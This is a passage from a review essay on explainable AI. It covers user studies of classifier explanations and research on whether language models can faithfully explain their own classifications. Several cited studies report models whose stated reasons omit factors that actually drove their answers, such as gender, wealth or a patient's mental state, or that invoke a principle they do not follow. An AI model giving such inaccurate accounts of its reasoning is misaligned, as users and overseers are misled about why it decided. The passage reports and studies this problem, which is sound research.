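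This is one of the more encouraging results, but the study's design weakens it. Every dermatologist saw the same 16 images twice, first without explanations and then with them. No group saw the images twice without explanations, so some of the gain could come from seeing them a second time. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors rarely remember medical images, though they cite studies of radiology rather than dermatology. Practice with the task may also improve doctors' performance, even if they have forgotten the images.

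Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, avoided this problem by assigning 31 medical geneticists to two groups at random. The doctors looked at 18 photographs of faces and chose one of five genetic syndromes or "unaffected". They then saw each photograph again, either with the classifier's output alone or also with heatmaps and scores for the importance of the eyes, nose and mouth. The researchers had picked the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on a third of them. Accuracy changed between the two views by this many percentage points:

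| | Output alone (18 doctors) | Output and explanation (13 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Classifier wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |
| All photographs | +5.6 | +3.1 |

The differences between the groups are small compared with the variation among doctors. Wrong outputs had a much larger effect. They led many specialists to give up correct diagnoses, and explanations did almost nothing to prevent this. Confidence fell slightly more after wrong outputs in the group with explanations, so the heatmaps may have raised some doubts, but these doubts did not lead to better diagnoses.

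In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and called this research "methodologically fragile". In several studies, clinicians made better decisions when the explanations used similar examples or medical concepts, while attributions more often improved only doctors' opinions of the system. The three studies above fit this pattern, since only the dermatologists had explanations in medical terms, but their designs differ and they are too few to establish it. Haag's analysis also did not include concepts as a separate type of explanation.

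### More confidence without better answers

An explanation can make people surer of an answer without improving it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, then could change their answer after seeing the system's output and again after seeing its explanation. The explanation was either a heatmap or a text written by a language model.

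| | Right answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the output | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People's accuracy improved when they saw the output, but not when they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, and by just 0.2 points. Some of that rise may come from considering the same puzzle a third time, since nobody did that without an explanation. A designer who asked only how confident users felt would have concluded that the explanations worked.

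The participants also relied on the system too little, and the explanations did not fix this either. They knew it had been right about 76% of the time in the past. If that rate held for these puzzles, they would have done far better by accepting every output.

In other settings, explanations may encourage people to rely too much on a classifier. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with a fallible system and showed some of them attributions. They counted how often people switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one, and from a wrong answer to its right one.

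They found two opposing effects on switches from a right answer to a wrong one. Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who saw it as transparent were less likely to adopt its wrong outputs. But those people also considered the system more competent and more responsible for the result, and people with either attitude adopted more wrong outputs. Perceived transparency had no comparable effects on switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

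This account of over-reliance is plausible, because people can take an explanation as a sign of the system's competence without checking it. The evidence is partly correlational, though, because the researchers controlled who saw explanations but not how much people trusted the system or whom they held responsible. People already inclined to follow the system may also have been more inclined to call it competent.

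### When can an explanation help someone catch a mistake?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only if they help the user verify the output. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem alone, a busy user will ignore it or accept the output unchecked. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested a similar idea with mazes. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and checking the suggested route took much less effort than finding one, but not when the maze was easy.

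To check an output, a user also needs knowledge from outside the record. Suppose a loan officer sees that the classifier rejected A because of high debt and the lack of a guarantor. If the officer knows that a guarantor signed this morning, she can tell from the explanation that the record is out of date and that correcting it will change the class. An officer who knows only what is in the record can tell that the classifier followed its rule, but the explanation gives her no indication of whether A would repay. The doctors in the pneumonia project could likewise recognise the asthma pattern as dangerous because they knew about intensive care, which was not among the model's inputs.

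On this account, an explanation helps only if it makes the output easier to check and the user knows something the classifier does not. Expertise alone is not enough, since the geneticists knew about faces and were still misled by wrong outputs that came with heatmaps.

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues supports the first condition but suggests that the second is too strict. Eighty people answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a language model. The researchers chose questions so that the model answered 60% of them correctly.

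| Help | Followed right outputs | Corrected wrong outputs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Output and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Output and explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Output and explanation by the model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

When people saw the model's explanations, they followed more of its right outputs, corrected more of its wrong ones, and did better than the model alone. Each question contained everything needed to answer it, so they had no relevant facts that the model lacked, but they could follow a written argument and notice a faulty step. The second condition should therefore be that the user can find the right answer independently, through either extra knowledge or their own reasoning. Reasoning is enough to answer a logic question, but not to determine whether an applicant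 will repay a loan.

The result needs repeating, as each group had only 20 people. It also did not carry over to visual puzzles. In a separate experiment with 100 people, written explanations had the lowest rate of corrected errors of any kind of help, at 16.2%, compared with 37.5% for a display of each option's probability, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Readers of a text about a visual pattern have to match every statement to the shapes, which may take as much effort as solving the puzzle. But this reason is offered after seeing the results, and it is useful for design only if researchers measure how long checking takes before they know whether the explanation helped.

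The benefit also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. From the formula, a user does better than the classifier only if

(1 − a) · c > a · (1 − r).

The people who read the model's explanations easily met this condition at a = 0.6, with 0.19 on the left and 0.06 on the right. If they behaved the same way with a classifier that was right 95% of the time, they would gain about 2 percentage points from correcting errors and lose about 10 from rejecting right outputs. An explanation that helps people improve on a mediocre classifier may therefore lead them to do worse than a very accurate one.

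Dividing the cases between the person and the system may work better than explaining all of them. In the visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities and decided every case themselves were right 60.5% of the time. Cohen and colleagues calculated that 69.5% of answers would have been right if the system had decided the cases where its top option was far more probable than the next, and people had decided the rest. This calculation was made afterwards from the same people's answers, so a new group might do less well.

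### Evidence for and against each option

Most explanations present the case for the class the classifier has chosen. This makes a wrong output look better supported than it is and gives the user little help in considering another class. Tim Miller, whose review of the social sciences found that people prefer contrastive explanations, proposed an alternative in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software would show the evidence for and against each option as the user considers it, instead of recommending one and then justifying it.

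A loan officer considering applicant A would see that sufficient income counts in favour of approval, while high debt and the missing guarantor count against it. The officer could then compare this with what they know about A. The stacked bars that Szafron and colleagues designed for molecular biologists are close to this kind of explanation, but they also show which class is most likely.

If Matschak and colleagues are right about over-reliance, this approach should reduce it, because users find it harder to leave responsibility to a system that makes no recommendation. It would also suit people who have an alternative in mind, since they could look directly at the evidence for it.

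The proposal's drawback is that it withholds the classifier's output, which has so far improved people's decisions much more than explanations have. Weighing the evidence for several options also takes longer than reading one answer, and users of a very accurate classifier would probably often choose a different option when the classifier was right. The evidence would still come from the classifier, so one that had learned the asthma pattern would list asthma as evidence of low risk. A doctor might catch that, but a less obvious pattern could mislead the doctor just as a wrong output does. The proposal therefore seems most promising where the user is about as accurate as the classifier and tends to make different mistakes.

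## Can a language model that classifies explain its own decision?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. If we give it a description of applicant A and ask "approve or reject?", it acts as a classifier by writing one of the two words. We can also ask it "why?", and it will answer in full sentences.

That answer is a second output. To produce it, the model reads the case, its first answer and the new question, and again writes a likely continuation. It can still use some of the numbers it computed while choosing the class, so an accurate report is possible. But people who explain loan refusals often mention debt, and a model that has learned from their writing may do the same whether or not A's debt affected its decision. Asking for the reasoning before the class solves only part of the problem, because the class can then depend on the written steps but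 also on things they leave out.

Researchers therefore test these explanations much as they test others, by changing the input and running the model again. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) tested several kinds of self-explanation this way and found that faithfulness depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task.

### Does the stated reason affect the class?

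In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, skills and personality but never gender. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

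Their general method works as follows:

1. A second language model lists the factors in a question, such as the candidates' ages.
2. It rewrites the question several times, changing or removing one factor each time.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. The researchers measure each factor's effect on the answers, and count how often the explanations present it as a reason.

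If x is the original question and x′ a version with one factor changed, the factor's effect is the average over all such versions of

Σ P(y | x′) · log [ P(y | x′) / P(y | x) ], summed over the possible answers y.

This is 0 if the change makes no difference to the answers. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the factors' effects and how often the explanations mention them. The scores, with 90% intervals, were:

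| | Questions about social stereotypes | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

Each column is based on only 30 questions, and the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. What the explanations left out is more informative.

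One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checked the oven temperature, and GPT-4o had to say which of them was "generally incompetent". It almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, the model often chose the man who had asked for help, although the actions were just as ambiguous. Its explanation had therefore omitted a large part of the reason for the original answer, even though that answer was sensible. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social groups.

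In a medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose a treatment for a young woman with signs of an eating disorder. Its explanations always mentioned her vital signs but never her mental state on arrival, which affected the answer more than four times as much.

The factor a model names as most important can affect its choice even when another factor matters more. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) examines 314 choices in which the named factor differed from the one inferred from the model's behaviour. Removing the inferred factor changed the choice in 59.2% of cases, and removing the named factor changed it in 36.0%.

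### Can the model name the smallest change?

A language model can also answer "why not?" by editing the case so that its class would change. To check whether an edit is the smallest possible, researchers need to know how the model classifies every nearby case. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this feasible with three small data sets that contained every combination of two to four variables. The tasks were to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million and whether a patient has heart disease. They ran seven models on all the cases, between 1,600 and 1,936 per data set, and then asked for a counterfactual for each one. For edits that changed the class, they measured

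excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*),

where x′ is the model's edited case and x* is the closest case that the model puts in the other class. A distance of 1 spans the whole data set.

When the researchers asked for a change that would reverse the decision, the models nearly always supplied one, but it was much larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 was asked to change a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. That answer is correct but reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's decision changes. Telling applicant A to get both low debt and a guarantor would have the same fault.

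The researchers then asked for the smallest change that would work. The results for o3 were:

| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the class | 100% | about 40% |
| Excess distance of those edits (income, houses, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Cases where it found a closest alternative (same order) | 4%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 24%, 18% |

The other models had the same problem. On the income data, the average share of edits that changed the class fell from 97% to 36%. Anyone who acts on an edit is worse off if it is too small than if it is too large, because an applicant who makes too small a change will be rejected again.

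Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in 30 written reasoning records from DeepSeek-R1 70B. The model wrote about the classifier as if it were another system, and never discussed how it would itself classify the edited case. Instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. An inability to measure distance was not the cause, at least for o3, which picked the closest of four cases in all 1,000 trials. Unstable decisions were not the main cause either, since 91% of the edits by Llama 3.3 70B that had failed on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

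Developers can partly avoid the problem by having the model propose many edits, running it on each one and keeping the smallest that changes the classification. The result then doesn't depend on the model's ability to predict its own classifications.

These runs need to take place in a new conversation, as Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, show. They tested seven open models on six data sets. The table gives the percentage of edits that led to the intended answer on three of them, first in a new conversation and then with the earlier exchange still in view:

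| | Income over $50,000 | Film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 6 / 19 | 42 / 32 | 4 / 17 |
| Llama 70B | 67 / 99 | 94 / 86 | 13 / 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 68 / 99 | 84 / 82 | 6 / 52 |
| Mistral 24B | 53 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 0 / 86 |
| Gemma 9B | 0 / 0 | 98 / 100 | 2 / 21 |
| Gemma 27B | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 | 6 / 85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 34 / 50 | 92 / 54 | 3 / 54 |

In the mathematics task, the model had to rewrite a problem so that its own answer would become a given number. Llama 70B rewrote one problem to get the answer 25, but the correct answer to the new problem was 22, and the model answered 26. Success rates were far higher when the earlier exchange was still in the model's context, probably because it contained the target number.

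Larger models may be better at editing a text so that their own classification of it changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed the model's class rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found that Llama 70B beat Llama 8B on all six data sets, but size made no consistent difference for Gemma or Mistral.

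Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the reasons for their classification before editing the text. The edits became smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but they changed the classification less often. Judging the explanations by how sensible they looked would therefore have favored the less faithful ones.

### Stated weights and measured weights

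To find out whether a model can report how much each variable counts, researchers need to know the true weights. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created them by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One character always chose between two flats, for example, and another between two refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character preferred the option with the higher total

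w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + w₅o₅,

where the o's are the option's attribute values and the w's are random weights between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense about flats was no help in guessing them.

The researchers then used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights the models were using, and asked the models in separate conversations to state those weights. The correlation between stated and measured weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were about 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' statements were therefore informative about their weights, though a correlation of 0.54 accounts for less than a third of the variation.

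Further training on the correct weights for half the characters raised the models' correlations for the other half to about 0.75. Their reports also improved for preferences that the researchers had not trained into them, which matters more in practice because nobody knows the weights behind those preferences in advance.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that accurate reports can also develop without such examples, after long training on decisions alone. As training went on, the learned preferences moved to earlier layers of the network, so the later layers that put things into words may be able to use them. When a model's reports were accurate, its decisions and reports also depended on more similar parts of the network. This similarity might one day be used to check a report without knowing the right answer, but so far that has worked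 only in a restricted setting.

Other researchers train models to describe their internal computations directly. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe, among other things, how particular input words influenced the output. A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. But the skill may not extend far beyond the training examples. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), training improved models' reports of their own internal signals at new positions in a text, but not for neurons or layers left out of training.

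### Do the explanations help others predict the model?

An incomplete explanation may still tell people something about what the model will do next. Two of the researchers who had found the counterfactuals unreliable later reached a more favourable result with this test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model classified cases from seven data sets on subjects such as diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and explained its answers. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. For most data sets, the similar case was a real one that differed in at most two variables. The measure was

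gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains ranging from 11% to 37%. The gains were largest on diabetes (43% on average) and smallest on moral dilemmas (6%).

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. They conclude that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. This seems right, but that information accounts for only a small part of the gain, since the other models' explanations provided roughly nine tenths of it. Most of the gain therefore came from what a capable model would guess from the case and the answer.

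Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the similar case wrong. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. In the income data, however, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race or sex. This suggests that the explanations often failed to describe how the models used relevant variables, rather than concealing a bias.

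Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that a language model's explanations of its answers helped both people and language models predict how it would answer altered questions. The questions were yes/no and required general knowledge. Accuracy rose by an average of about 30 percentage points when a weaker language model made the predictions and 15 when a stronger one did, as the stronger model had predicted more answers correctly without explanations. Explanations written after the answer were about as useful as step-by-step reasoning.

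### What do written explanations do to readers?

People who can predict what a model will do may still not know when to follow it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to consider eight factual claims, such as whether all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. A language model had labelled each claim true or false, and half its labels were wrong. Participants saw the label and the model's certainty, and could open two evidence documents. One group also saw an explanation of the label, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Participants then decided whether to use the label or do more research.

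Participants used 73% of the right labels and 36% of the wrong ones. Explanations made no clear difference. Participants used 39% of the wrong labels with an explanation of the label, 32% with an explanation of the uncertainty and 36% with neither, and these differences could be due to chance.

Reported trust in the system was higher among people who used the explanations more often to decide (a correlation of 0.26) and lower among those who used the evidence more often (−0.29). Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes this study, calls the same questionnaire a measure of self-reported reliance. On that reading, the correlations are with reliance rather than trust.

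Both correlations are small, and they don't show that reading explanations makes people rely on a system more. Distrust may come before the reading, as it did for the participant who wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". It is also unclear how well the questionnaire reflects what people did. Warren and colleagues report that people with more trust used the labels more often overall but less often within each of the three groups, and these results are hard to reconcile.

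Participants who had an explanation read less of the evidence. Only 55% to 57% of them opened all of it, compared with 83% of those without an explanation. Reading less did not noticeably increase the use of wrong labels, perhaps because nearly everyone still opened at least one document. The evidence was on the same screen, however. In earlier studies that linked to it on other sites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked, so in such systems most users may read only the written explanation.
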